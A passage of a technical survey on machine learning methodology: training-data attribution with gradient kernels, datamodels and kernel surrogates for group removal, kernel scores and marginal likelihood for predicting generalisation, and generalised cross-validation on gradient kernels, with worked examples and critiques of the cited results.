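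Results vary more in comparisons with word matching. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. It identifies redundant documents and distractors as causes of lower attribution performance, so differences between the datasets may explain some of the variation.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the method closest to the kernels in this section. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it replaces the trained network with its linear approximation, shortens the gradients by random projection, and averages the estimates over a few networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses its errors when the test point is a copy of a training point and when it is independent of all of them. Between these two cases, both the true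 influence and the errors shrink in proportion to the correlation between the test point and the training point. TRAK can therefore separate strongly related training items from unrelated ones, which is enough for a shortlist, but it is less reliable for ordering thousands of weakly related items.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) combines estimates from up to 30 training runs on CIFAR-10. Averaging over networks in this way should predict how a missing training item affects a typical network of the family, rather than one particular network. The average is also a fairer match for tests that retrain from new seeds.

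*MAGIC* (2025) suggests that methods lose a lot of accuracy by looking only at the finished network. MAGIC and similar methods use the training run itself. Its predictions almost perfectly matched the results of retraining without a random 1 per cent of the data, while rival methods often had rank correlations below 0.4. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out because it does not scale well to many queries. A gradient kernel, once computed, can rank the training data for any number of predictions, so it is still a sensible way to choose which items to test by retraining.

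None of these tests used a kernel fitted to network predictions, so the direct evidence for GP leave-one-out scores is still the one-dimensional experiment by Li and colleagues. Repeating it on a small regression dataset with several features, with distance to the nearest training point as a baseline, would need only a few thousand short training runs.

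## Predicting the effect of removing groups of training data

Leave-one-out scores can miss a group that matters, such as a pair of duplicates. Someone who wants to drop a whole data source or one of a network's training tasks has to predict the effect of removing many items at once.

A different kind of surrogate can predict the effect of removing groups of training data. Its input is a list of zeros and ones showing which training items, or groups of items, are in the training set. Its output is the result of training on them, such as the test loss. The researcher trains the network on some random subsets, records the results, and fits the surrogate to them so that it can predict the result for any other subset. The surrogate uses no information about the items' content. If it is built from a kernel, the kernel compares two lists, so the Gram matrix has one row for each sampled subset instead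 of one for each data point.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a weighted sum as the function. For a fixed test image, they predicted

$$g(s) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if training item $i$ is in the subset and 0 if not. The output was the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They fitted the weights by least squares with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. Each network started from new random weights, so the result describes a network family.

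For CIFAR-10 they trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. Eight GPUs could train 40,000 of these networks a day, so the whole set took the equivalent of about a week. They used the same networks for every test image. Fitting without the penalty on all 300,000 networks gave a larger error than fitting with it on 10,000.

On new random halves, the predicted margins correlated with the true ones at above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others. A harder test was to remove chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. For a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues found a group of fewer than 40 training images whose removal made the average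 network misclassify the test image. The best rival method needed to remove more than 600.

The linear form is still in use. *DataMIL* (2025) uses it to choose training data for robots, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes it as a reasonable approximation in practice.

### When effects do not add up

Suppose a network can train on two extra tasks. The test loss is 0 if both are present or both are absent, and 1 if only one is present. If each task is in half of the sampled subsets, the average loss is 0.5 with or without either task. The linear surrogate therefore has a coefficient of zero for each task and predicts that removing one has no effect, but removing one from the full set raises the loss from 0 to 1.

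Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, derived a general formula for this error. They write the outcome as a constant plus a term for each item, each pair, each triple and so on. The best linear surrogate captures the constant and the single-item terms, so its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the remaining terms. The loss in the example is $0.5 - 0.5\,x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $+1$ if the corresponding task is present and $-1$ if it is absent, so the error is 0.25, which is all of the variance.

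Saunshi and colleagues estimate this error before training enough networks to fit a surrogate. They train networks on pairs of overlapping subsets and average the product of the two outputs. As the overlap shrinks, the contribution of pairs and triples of training items to this average falls faster than that of single items, so the two can be separated. The number of networks needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the training set. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the estimated error was below 10 per cent of the mean squared margin. This threshold is lenient because the mean squared margin includes the square of the average margin, so an example with a large average margin would meet it even if the surrogate predicted none of the variation between subsets.

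Some interactions between training examples come from the choice of which output to predict. Suppose a network recognises a rare object only if its training set contains more than half of a certain group of related images. Removing one image usually has no effect, but removing many makes the network fail, so the effects on the probability of a correct answer are far from additive. Saunshi and colleagues show that if this probability follows a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve instead of jumping suddenly, its log-odds are exactly additive. A linear surrogate of the margin is therefore worth trying before a more complicated surrogate of the loss.

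### A radial kernel on subsets

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, replaced the weighted sum with kernel ridge regression. They divide the training data into groups, which they call tasks, and compare two subsets with a radial kernel, which is the squared exponential kernel with one lengthscale for all groups:

$$k(s,s') = \exp\big(-\gamma\lVert s-s'\rVert^2\big).$$

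For lists of zeros and ones, the squared distance is the number of groups in exactly one of the two subsets. Each such group multiplies the similarity by $e^{-\gamma}$.

In the two-task example, let $\gamma = 0.5$ and the ridge penalty be 0.1. Fitted to one observation of each of the four subsets, the kernel surrogate predicts a loss of 0.18 with both tasks or neither and 0.79 with only one. Its predicted increase in loss from removing one task is therefore 0.61, while the true increase is 1 and the linear prediction is 0.

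The kernel's predictions can also be badly wrong for combinations missing from the sample. If the sample lacks the subset with neither task, and there is no ridge penalty, the surrogate predicts a loss of 1.21 for that subset, but the true loss is 0. Zhang, Duan and Zhang prove that a radial kernel can match any function of the subsets exactly, but their construction uses the outcome for every subset, and 25 groups have about 34 million subsets.

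#### Avoiding retraining

Zhang, Duan and Zhang avoid training a network on every sampled subset by expanding the network's output to first order around its initial weights, usually those of a pretrained model. For each subset, they find the weight change that best fits the retained data under this linear approximation, and compute the test loss from it. With squared loss and a ridge penalty, this fit would be kernel ridge regression with the gradient kernel. They compute the gradients once and shorten them by random projection, so each subset then takes only a few seconds.

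The abstract gives a relative error below 2 per cent for this approach, and the introduction gives one below 1 per cent for the first-order approximation itself. The paper's table lists 2.40 per cent for modular arithmetic, 1.02 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.5 for the other two settings. These errors are relative to the network's output, but the surrogate has to predict differences between subsets. If removing a group changes the output by 3 per cent, an error of 2.4 per cent could hide most of the effect, unless the error is similar for all subsets and cancels.

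#### The link to influence functions

Zhang, Duan and Zhang also explain when linear surrogates agree with influence functions computed for the training weight of a whole group. If the groups hardly interact, the linear coefficients approximately equal the influence functions at the full training set. Interactions add to each coefficient a term that depends on the share of groups left out of the sampled subsets.

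Suppose the loss varies smoothly with the two tasks' weights as $s_1+s_2-2s_1s_2$. Each task then has an influence of $-1$ at the full set. If each subset includes a task with probability $p$, the task's linear coefficient is $1-2p$, which is $-0.8$ for $p=0.9$ and zero for $p=0.5$. Sampling nearly complete subsets thus gives a good estimate of the effect of removing one task. But the linear surrogate for $p=0.9$ predicts that removing both tasks will raise the loss by 1.6, when removing both actually leaves it at 0.

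The test of the agreement used logistic regression on 455 medical records. The linear coefficients had a correlation of 0.98 with actual leave-one-out retraining, and the influence functions had a correlation of 0.97. Logistic regression has a single best solution, and removing one record barely moves it, so additive effects are expected here.

#### Results

The main experiments cover four settings:

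- For CIFAR-10, the groups are 50 random sets of 1,000 images.
- For modular arithmetic, a small transformer learns to compute $a+b$ or $a^2+ab+b^2$ modulo 97, and the 25 groups contain different ranges of $a$ and $b$.
- For in-context learning, the language model Qwen3-8B receives four worked examples in its prompt, chosen from 50. The surrogate predicts the model's loss from the choice of examples, so this setting involves no training.
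- For reinforcement learning, a simulated robot trains on seven of ten tasks.

The table gives the residual error of each surrogate. The degree-1 kernel is the inner product of two lists, and the degree-2 kernel is its square.

| Setting | Linear surrogate | Degree-1 kernel | Degree-2 kernel | Radial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
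| In-context learning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The degree-1 kernel also gives a linear function, but with a ridge penalty. For modular arithmetic, it achieves most of the reduction in error without modeling any interactions. It achieves little of the reduction for CIFAR-10, so a nonlinear surrogate seems necessary there.

The abstract also reports a 25 per cent higher correlation with leave-one-out retraining, but the experiments instead measure the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes over sampled subsets. The radial kernel and the linear surrogate scored 0.30 and 0.18 on addition, 0.52 and 0.44 on the quadratic task, and 0.80 and 0.76 on the robot tasks. For Qwen3-8B, they scored 0.37 and 0.33 on judging film reviews and 0.54 and 0.43 on tracking coin flips. The kernel's relative gains average 25 per cent, or 15 per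 cent without addition, where its score had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. The arithmetic and robot experiments used 40 of 50 subsets for fitting, which left only ten for testing. The rank correlation between two unrelated lists of ten items has a standard deviation of 0.33.

A sensitivity test suggests that interactions explain little of the gain on Qwen3-8B. Zhang, Duan and Zhang varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001. At the lowest value, any two prompts have a kernel value above 0.9999, and the surrogate is almost exactly linear. Its rank correlation was still 0.51, against 0.54 for the best setting, though its residual error was larger (1.02 against 0.65), as one would expect from a penalty that pulls all predictions towards a constant. On coin flips, the task whose result matches that of the best setting, the ordinary linear surrogate scored 0.43. Plain least squares can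 easily overfit when fitting 50 coefficients to 80 prompts, so the ridge penalty may account for most of the improvement. A linear surrogate with the same penalty would have been a fairer baseline.

### Samples with several modalities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution*, extended the method to samples that combine several kinds of data (modalities), such as a satellite image of a road and a table of traffic statistics. The researcher can now remove a whole sample or only its image. A radial kernel on one long list of zeros and ones would count the removal of a two-part sample as two separate differences. The structured kernel treats the two kinds of removal separately:

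$$K(S,S') = e^{-\gamma_1 a}\,e^{-\gamma_2 b}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of samples present in only one of the two selections, and $b$ is the number of modality differences within samples present in both.

Not every choice of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ gives a valid kernel. With $\gamma_1=0$, an absent sample would count as identical to both its image-only and its table-only version, although these differ from each other. For two modalities, Ziniu Zhang and colleagues prove that $K$ is valid if $\gamma_2>0$ and

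$$\gamma_1 \ge \tfrac12\log\frac{3-e^{-\gamma_2}}{1+e^{-\gamma_2}} .$$

A value of $\gamma_1 = 0.55$ is always enough.

They also bound the surrogate's error. Let $\lambda$ be the ridge penalty for the average squared error, and let $\rho$ be an upper bound on the norm of the true loss function. This norm is large if the loss changes abruptly between subsets that are similar under the kernel. If the number of sampled subsets is at least of order $\frac1\lambda\log\frac1{\lambda\delta}$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the mean squared error is at most $6\lambda\rho^2$. The proof requires independently sampled subsets and exact losses, but the experiments use approximate losses.

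The bound is more useful for showing what makes the problem hard than for choosing a sample size. With one modality, the structured kernel is an ordinary radial kernel. For the two-task example, $\rho^2$ is 6.8 if $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ and about 2,550 if $\gamma_1 = 0.02$, so a broad kernel makes the interaction much harder to learn. Even with $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, the bound falls below the error of a constant prediction only after well over a hundred samples, although there are just four different subsets.

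The Gaussian-process surrogate's rank correlation averaged 0.62 both on traffic accidents in six US states and on six standard multimodal tasks, compared with 0.44 and 0.41 for linear surrogates. The abstract's figure of 57.8 per cent higher correlation is an average of relative gains, so the tasks on which every rival did badly have the most influence on it. Replacing a flat radial kernel with the structured one improved the score by 9.6 per cent on three states, only about a third of the advantage over linear surrogates there. Ziniu Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 selections of 25 clusters because selecting individual samples was too noisy and took too much computation. The fitted surrogate therefore has little basis for distinguishing samples within a cluster.

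### Choosing the subsets and deciding whether to fit a surrogate

When there are only a few groups and each is removed on its own, retraining directly is often better than using a surrogate. Leaving out each of 25 groups in turn takes 26 training runs, about half the number of subsets in the arithmetic experiment. A surrogate is more useful for predicting the effects of many combinations, since 25 groups make 300 pairs, or when each outcome takes little compute to obtain, as with prompts or an accurate first-order approximation.

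Random subsets also reduce noise, because every run provides information about every group. With 1,000 runs, 25 groups and additive effects, a linear surrogate fitted to random halves estimates each effect with a standard error about 3.6 times smaller than that of direct leave-one-out comparisons. However, it estimates an average effect over half-sized training sets, which may differ from the effect of removing a group from the full set.

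A surrogate can learn an interaction only if the sample includes the relevant combinations. If each of 25 groups has a 90 per cent chance of being in a subset, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of 40 subsets leaves out both groups in a given pair. Any prediction for removing both is then an extrapolation. The Qwen3-8B experiment has the opposite problem, because at least 60 per cent of its pairs of examples never appear together. Its 80 fitting prompts contain at most 480 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

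The size of the subsets also determines which groups a surrogate can reveal. Suppose a training set contains ten near-copies of a test image. A random half of the set almost always includes at least one copy, so each copy seems unimportant. A random tenth includes none of them about 35 per cent of the time, which makes their shared effect visible. For some CIFAR-10 images, Ilyas and colleagues found that surrogates fitted to random tenths revealed near-duplicates that surrogates fitted to random halves did not.

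The test subsets should therefore resemble the removals of interest. Someone who plans to delete two data sources from the full set should retrain without a few such pairs and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. Treating the kernel surrogate as a GP also gives a variance for each prediction without extra training. In the example with the missing fourth subset, the predicted loss of 1.21 has a standard deviation of 0.63, which suggests that this subset needs its own training run.

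## Predicting generalisation by comparing fitted kernels

Someone choosing a network for a dataset must pick an architecture, a nonlinearity and a learning rate. Li and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing the candidates, both based on the kernel fitted to each network family's predictions. One score compares that kernel's lengthscales with those of a kernel fitted to the training data. The other is the marginal likelihood of the training data under the family's kernel.

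### Comparing lengthscales

If networks have learned the right function, their predictions at new inputs should vary quickly along the same features as the data do, and slowly along the rest. Li and colleagues turn this idea into a number in three steps:

1. Fit a Matérn-5/2 kernel, with a separate lengthscale for each feature, to the training inputs and their labels.
2. Fit another kernel of the same form to the trained networks' predictions at the validation inputs.
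3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of lengthscales across the features.

They expected a low correlation to go with a large generalisation gap (test error minus training error). The score does not use the validation labels.

Here is an invented example with four features. Each lengthscale is a multiple of the feature's range.

| Kernel fitted to | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Correlation with the data |
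|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | |
| Family A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 0.996 |
| Family B | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.48 |
| Family B, refitted | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40 | 0.93 |
| Family C | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 1 |

Family A's predictions vary much as the data do. Family B's predictions hardly change along feature 1, where the data change fastest, and its correlation is low. Li and colleagues show a similar mismatch for a network family with a large gap. Along two of the features, the lengthscale was above 1 for the predictions and below 1 for the data.

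The last two rows show how the score can mislead. Lengthscales of 3.2 and 40 both mean that the predictions vary little along feature 4, and a fit may not distinguish them well. Yet changing one to the other raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.93. Family C's lengthscales are all three times too long, so its functions are much too smooth, but its correlation is perfect because multiplying every lengthscale by the same factor doesn't affect it. It would be safer to cap long lengthscales (say at 5) and average the absolute differences between their logarithms. That gives 0.12 for A, 0.70 and 0.64 for the two versions of B, and 0.80 for C.

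#### Across datasets

In their first study, Li and colleagues trained ensembles of 25 networks on regression datasets from the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository (UCI). The networks had two layers of 128 units with one of four nonlinearities: ReLU, its smoother variants SiLU and GELU, or tanh. Training stopped after 100, 200 or 1,500 steps, or earlier if the training error reached zero. The four nonlinearities and three step limits gave twelve network families.

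For each family, Li and colleagues plotted the generalisation gap against the lengthscale correlation, with one point per dataset. The relation was negative in every family, with Pearson correlations from −0.856 to −0.528 and Spearman correlations from −0.868 to −0.716. To check for outliers, they dropped each dataset in turn and recomputed the Pearson correlation, which stayed moderately to strongly negative.

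Each of these correlations compares datasets for a fixed network family, so it shows on which datasets that family will generalise badly, not which family to choose. Dataset size could produce the same pattern. A dataset with 300 rows leaves 216 for training and 24 for validation. Networks easily overfit 216 rows, which makes the gap large. The 24 validation inputs also give poor estimates of the lengthscales, which lowers their correlation with the data even if the networks have learned the right function. Dropping one dataset at a time cannot rule out this explanation if several datasets are small. Comparing datasets of equal size, or cutting them all to the same number of rows, would test it.

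#### Across networks

A larger experiment held the dataset fixed and varied the network, which is closer to the practical problem. Li and colleagues combined the four nonlinearities with two depths (2 and 4 layers), two widths (32 and 64 units) and two learning rates (0.03 and 0.003). They trained 50 networks for each of the 32 combinations, for 500 steps each. The relation between lengthscale correlation and generalisation gap was negative on five of seven datasets and positive on the other two, pendulum and protein.

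Five out of seven is weak evidence by itself. If the sign on each dataset were a coin toss, at least five would come out negative 23 per cent of the time. The strength of the relation within each dataset also matters, but the 32 points are not independent. Many of them share a nonlinearity or a learning rate, so one group of networks can determine the sign.

This happened on pendulum, where the tanh networks produced the positive relation. Li and colleagues suggest that the Matérn kernel may describe tanh networks poorly, and note that the correlations for tanh were also lower in the first study. This explanation is plausible, but it would be a problem for the method. Someone choosing between tanh and ReLU needs a score that is equally reliable for both, and could not tell from the score alone that the kernel suits one better.

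For protein, they point to earlier work in which exact GP regression on the full training set still had high test error. If a GP cannot model the data, the data kernel's lengthscales mean little, and so does their correlation with anything else. A researcher can check for this problem in advance by measuring the GP's own error on held-out training labels.

Li and colleagues included only datasets in which every feature had more than two distinct values and the lengthscale correlations of the 32 families spanned more than 0.025. The spread requirement excludes datasets on which the score could hardly separate the candidates, so "five of seven" overstates how often the score would be useful on a new dataset. It does not in itself create a negative relation. The threshold is also low enough that small fitting errors could produce the required spread. In the four-feature example, shortening family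 B's first lengthscale from 2.8 to 2.7 changes its correlation by 0.03.

Even a reliable prediction of the gap would not be enough to choose a network. A network with a training error of 0.90 and a test error of 0.92 has a gap of 0.02, but it is far worse than one with errors of 0.05 and 0.20, which has a gap of 0.15. The gap ranks networks correctly only when their training errors are similar.

### Ranking families by marginal likelihood

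The other score predicts the test error itself. It is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under a GP with the kernel fitted to a family. If the family tends to produce functions that resemble the data, the marginal likelihood should be high and the test error low.

#### Synthetic tests

Li and colleagues first tried this in a case where the kernel is known from theory. They trained two families of networks to learn $\sin(0.5x)$, one with sine units and the other with units based on the S-shaped error function (erf). All the networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Under the infinite-width kernels, the log marginal likelihood of the target was 146.01 for the sine family and −2,924.45 for the erf family. The sine networks had the lower test error at both learning rates tried.

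The size of that difference does not measure how much better the sine networks are. If the assumed noise variance is $10^{-5}$, a component of the target that the kernel cannot represent lowers the log marginal likelihood by 3,000 when its squared values sum to only 0.06.

Li and colleagues then used kernels fitted to the small sine and ReLU networks from the section on reading a kernel, where each kernel assigned the higher density to functions from its own family. When they trained both families on such functions, each family also had the lower test error on its own functions. This confirms that the method works when one family is exactly right for the task.

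The last synthetic test used a noisy version of $\sin(0.5x)$ and hidden layers of 256 units.

| Hidden layers | Log marginal likelihood, sine | Log marginal likelihood, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.28 | −662.81 |
| 3 | −368.57 | −1,547.43 |

The sine networks had the lower test error with ordinary gradient descent and with Adam at two learning rates. Li and colleagues present this as a case where neither family should have an advantage beforehand, but the target is a sine wave and the sine networks are made of sine units. The target and the winning networks are related in the same way in the test with the erf networks, so none of the synthetic tests compares two families on a target unrelated to both.

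The kernels in these tests describe untrained networks, so each family's score is the same for every optimiser and learning rate. The score can rank sine above ReLU under each training procedure, but it cannot be used to compare the procedures.

#### Real data and jitter

On the UCI datasets, Li and colleagues fitted the kernels to trained networks, so the learning rate could affect the score. Across the 32 families, a higher marginal likelihood went with a lower test error on five of the seven datasets. This result, from the experiment mentioned in the section on fitting, was sensitive to the jitter of 0.5.

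A jitter of 0.5 is large, since they had scaled the labels to a variance of 1. Some jitter is still needed, and not only for numerical reasons, because training labels usually contain noise and network predictions do not. If the jitter is much smaller than the label noise, the kernel has to fit the noise as part of the function. Kernels with short lengthscales, including those of overfitted networks, do this best. If the jitter is too large, smooth kernels have an advantage, as in the earlier three-point example.

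It would be better to keep each family's kernel fixed and choose the noise variance that maximises the marginal likelihood of the training labels. If doubling or halving that variance still changes the ranking of families, the ranking is too fragile to use.

### Why marginal likelihood and generalisation diverge

A more general objection to the score would apply even if everyone knew the right noise variance. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would generate the training data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that this differs from what people want to know when they choose a model, which is how well it will predict new data after learning from the training data.

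The chain rule of probability shows the difference:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Each term in the log marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts one data point from those before it. The last terms resemble a test of the trained model. The first terms measure predictions made with almost no data, yet they have equal weight in the sum. A model with a vague prior scores badly on these early terms even if it soon learns to predict well.

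For example, suppose the data are 100 draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior for that mean is a Gaussian centred on zero. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 but moves the estimate of the mean by only about 0.01 per cent, so the predictions are practically the same.

Ranking models by marginal likelihood can also be wrong. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies, whose typical size fell as the square of the frequency. They compared a model with all nine frequencies and one with only the lowest three, giving every coefficient a prior variance of 1. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. The nine-frequency model predicted the next point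 better after about 50 points, but its marginal likelihood stayed lower until almost 300. With a prior that matched the coefficients' true sizes, it did well on both measures.

Lotfi and colleagues also studied 25 image classifiers of different depths and widths, using the Laplace approximation to estimate the marginal likelihood. With a narrow prior on the weights, higher estimates correlated with higher test accuracy. As the prior widened, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. Tuning a separate prior variance for each layer made the correlation positive again. With a single variance for all layers, it was still negative among the plain convolutional networks.

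#### Does the objection apply to fitted kernels?

Kernels fitted to untrained networks may predict generalisation poorly, because a family of networks whose initial functions look nothing like the target may still learn the target quickly.

A kernel fitted to trained networks is less open to the criticism of vagueness, because the networks have already adapted to the data. But this adaptation weakens a theoretical argument for the score. PAC-Bayes theory gives high-probability upper bounds on the error on new data, and for models with a bounded loss, one such bound improves as the marginal likelihood rises. The bound requires a model fixed before looking at the data. Comparing 32 such models would loosen it only slightly, by a term of $\log 32 \approx 3.5$. The guarantee no longer holds for kernels fitted to networks that trained on the same data, as Lotfi and colleagues explain for any prior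 tuned to its own training set.

#### The replies

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) had recently defended this practice, arguing that the marginal likelihood of the training data, estimated with the Laplace approximation, is a workable way to choose the architecture and regularisation of deep networks. This method needs no validation data, which may be unavailable when, for example, a network must keep learning from new tasks. Lotfi and colleagues accept that tuning the prior can make the relation between marginal likelihood and generalisation positive, but say that the user cannot know in advance how many prior parameters to tune.

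Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms of the sum. For a GP, its logarithm is the log marginal likelihood of all the training data minus that of the subset used for conditioning, so anyone using Li and colleagues' score could switch to it with almost no extra work. Lotfi and colleagues tested it on regression with deep kernels, which use a network to transform the inputs before comparing them. When training data were scarce, kernels tuned with the conditional score predicted better than those tuned with the ordinary marginal likelihood, but the advantage disappeared as the data grew.

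Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, disputes the common argument for these scores that they implement Occam's razor, because a preference for simple explanations does not specify how to combine the scores of many data points. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, the longer version in ICLR Blogposts, recommends choosing a score according to how the model will be used. The marginal likelihood suits a model that keeps learning as each data point arrives, because it adds up the errors made along the way. Cross-validation is usually more reliable for a model that is trained once and then used. Fong and Holmes showed in 2020 that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of cross-validation scores over every possible size of held-out set, including sizes that leave almost no data for training.

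Kirsch also found a programming error. One panel in the first version of the image-classifier experiments showed an ordinary validation loss instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected it and reported the same pattern. They added that most of their experiments, including the one with sines and cosines, use exact values and had no such error. The error therefore does not invalidate the objection to the marginal likelihood.

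It is less clear whether the conditional score improves on validation loss. It tracked test accuracy better than the validation loss of a single set of weights did. When predictions were averaged over many sampled weights, Lotfi and colleagues report that validation loss did about as well as the conditional score, and Kirsch reports that it did better. The ICLR Blogposts article also includes a linear regression with 64 features in which the marginal likelihood failed to identify the best of three models. The conditional score, which conditioned on half of the available data, identified the best model only after 400 of the 500 training examples were available.

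The 2024 thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* suggests that averaging the predictions of several models may be more Bayesian than discarding all but one. Averaging would be easy to try with the 32 ensembles already trained.

### Comparison with validation error

For trained networks, both of Li and colleagues' scores require predictions at validation inputs. Those inputs were labelled in their experiments, so they could have computed the validation error immediately. Neither the paper nor its supplement compares the scores with this error.

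This comparison matters most for choosing a network. With 160 validation labels and normally distributed errors, the mean squared error has a standard error of about 11 per cent of its value. Differences between two families are often more precise because both are tested on the same inputs. Subtracting the training error also gives an estimate of the generalisation gap. These estimates require only a few networks per family, while Li and colleagues trained 25 or 50 and then fitted a GP.

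A fair test would rank the 32 families by validation error and by each kernel score, then check which ranking is closest to the ranking by test error. It could also check whether combining a kernel score with the validation error improves the prediction, because a score that predicts worse by itself might still add independent information, particularly when the validation set is small.

The scores have a clearer use when new inputs have no labels. Suppose a hospital has trained networks on its own patients and wants to know whether they will work at another hospital, where nobody has yet recorded the outcomes. A researcher can compare the lengthscales of the networks' predictions for the new patients with those of the original data. A mismatch would also point to the feature responsible, which a single error figure does not. The obvious baseline is how much predictions for the new patients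 vary across the ensemble, since measuring this requires neither labels nor a kernel.

Other predictors of generalisation are easier to compute. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Ru and colleagues (2021) summed the training losses of the last few epochs. After a short training run, this sum ranked architectures by final test performance better than early stopping or learning-curve extrapolation did.

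Larger networks would be a harder test for kernel scores, and experience with other predictors suggests that success on one collection of networks may not carry over to another. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) examined margins, which measure how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes. It used the networks of PGDL, a benchmark for predicting generalisation. A linear model based on hidden-layer margins, fitted to other networks with known accuracies, explained between 63 and 93 per cent of the variance in generalisation on six tasks. How well the margins worked depended more on the architecture family and dataset than on any particular hyperparameter.

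Li and colleagues' lengthscale comparison would need changes to work on image classifiers like these. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and a few hundred predictions are too few to estimate a separate lengthscale for each. Each image would first have to be summarised by far fewer numbers, and the result would depend on how well those numbers captured what the networks respond to.

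## Estimating test error from a gradient kernel

Measuring validation error requires labels that the network has not trained on. For kernel ridge regression, a formula can instead estimate the error on new data from the errors on the training data. Anyone who has computed a gradient kernel can get this estimate with little extra work. The formula applies only to the regression, and most of the published evidence does not address whether the network's own test error is similar.

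### Generalised cross-validation

In kernel ridge regression, the training residual of item $i$ equals its leave-one-out (LOO) residual multiplied by $\lambda[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}$, as the section on influential training points showed. Dividing each training residual by its factor and averaging the squares therefore gives the exact LOO error from a single fit. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1978, divides every residual by the average factor instead. That average depends only on the eigenvalues $e_1,\dots,e_N$ of the Gram matrix:

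$$\text{GCV} = \frac{\text{training error}}{\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+e_i}\Big)^2}.$$

The training error is the mean squared error. Each term $\lambda/(\lambda+e_i)$ is the fraction of the labels' component along one eigenvector that the regression leaves unfitted. If the regression fits its data closely, the average of these terms is small, and the formula scales up the small training error accordingly.

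The smooth three-point kernel has eigenvalues of 1.71, 1 and 0.29. With $\lambda = 1$, the three fractions are 0.37, 0.50 and 0.77, and their average is 0.548. For targets (0, 1, 0), the residuals are −0.14, 0.57 and −0.14, so the training error is 0.122 and the GCV estimate is $0.122/0.548^2 = 0.41$. The exact LOO error is 0.38. GCV is slightly higher because it divides the largest residual, at the middle point, by the average of 0.548, while exact LOO divides it by 0.571.

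| $\lambda$ | Training error | GCV | Exact LOO error |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Training error is lowest with the smallest penalty, but both estimates are lowest with a large one, because the neighbours of a spike predict it badly and a large penalty pulls every prediction towards zero. Three points are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with thousands, GCV is a practical way to choose $\lambda$ without validation data.

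### Kernels from large image classifiers

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on kernels from residual networks (ResNets). They took networks with 18 to 101 layers, pretrained on ImageNet, and gave them new random output layers. They then computed gradient kernels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and Food-101. They also computed a kernel from an untrained ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST. To save computation, they used the gradient of one random output and ran a separate regression for each class.

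The largest kernel covered 75,750 food images. In single precision, its Gram matrix takes up 23 gigabytes, while the gradients would take up 13 terabytes because ResNet-101 has 44 million weights.

For each kernel, Wei and colleagues varied the number of training images and the ridge penalty, and compared the estimates with the regression's squared error on test images. Over 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. For comparison, predicting zero for every class after centring the labels gives an error of at most 1. The agreement was nearly perfect for large penalties and slightly worse for small ones. It also held where test error was much higher than training error.

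The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the measured error over all combinations of dataset size and penalty.

| Dataset and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
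| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

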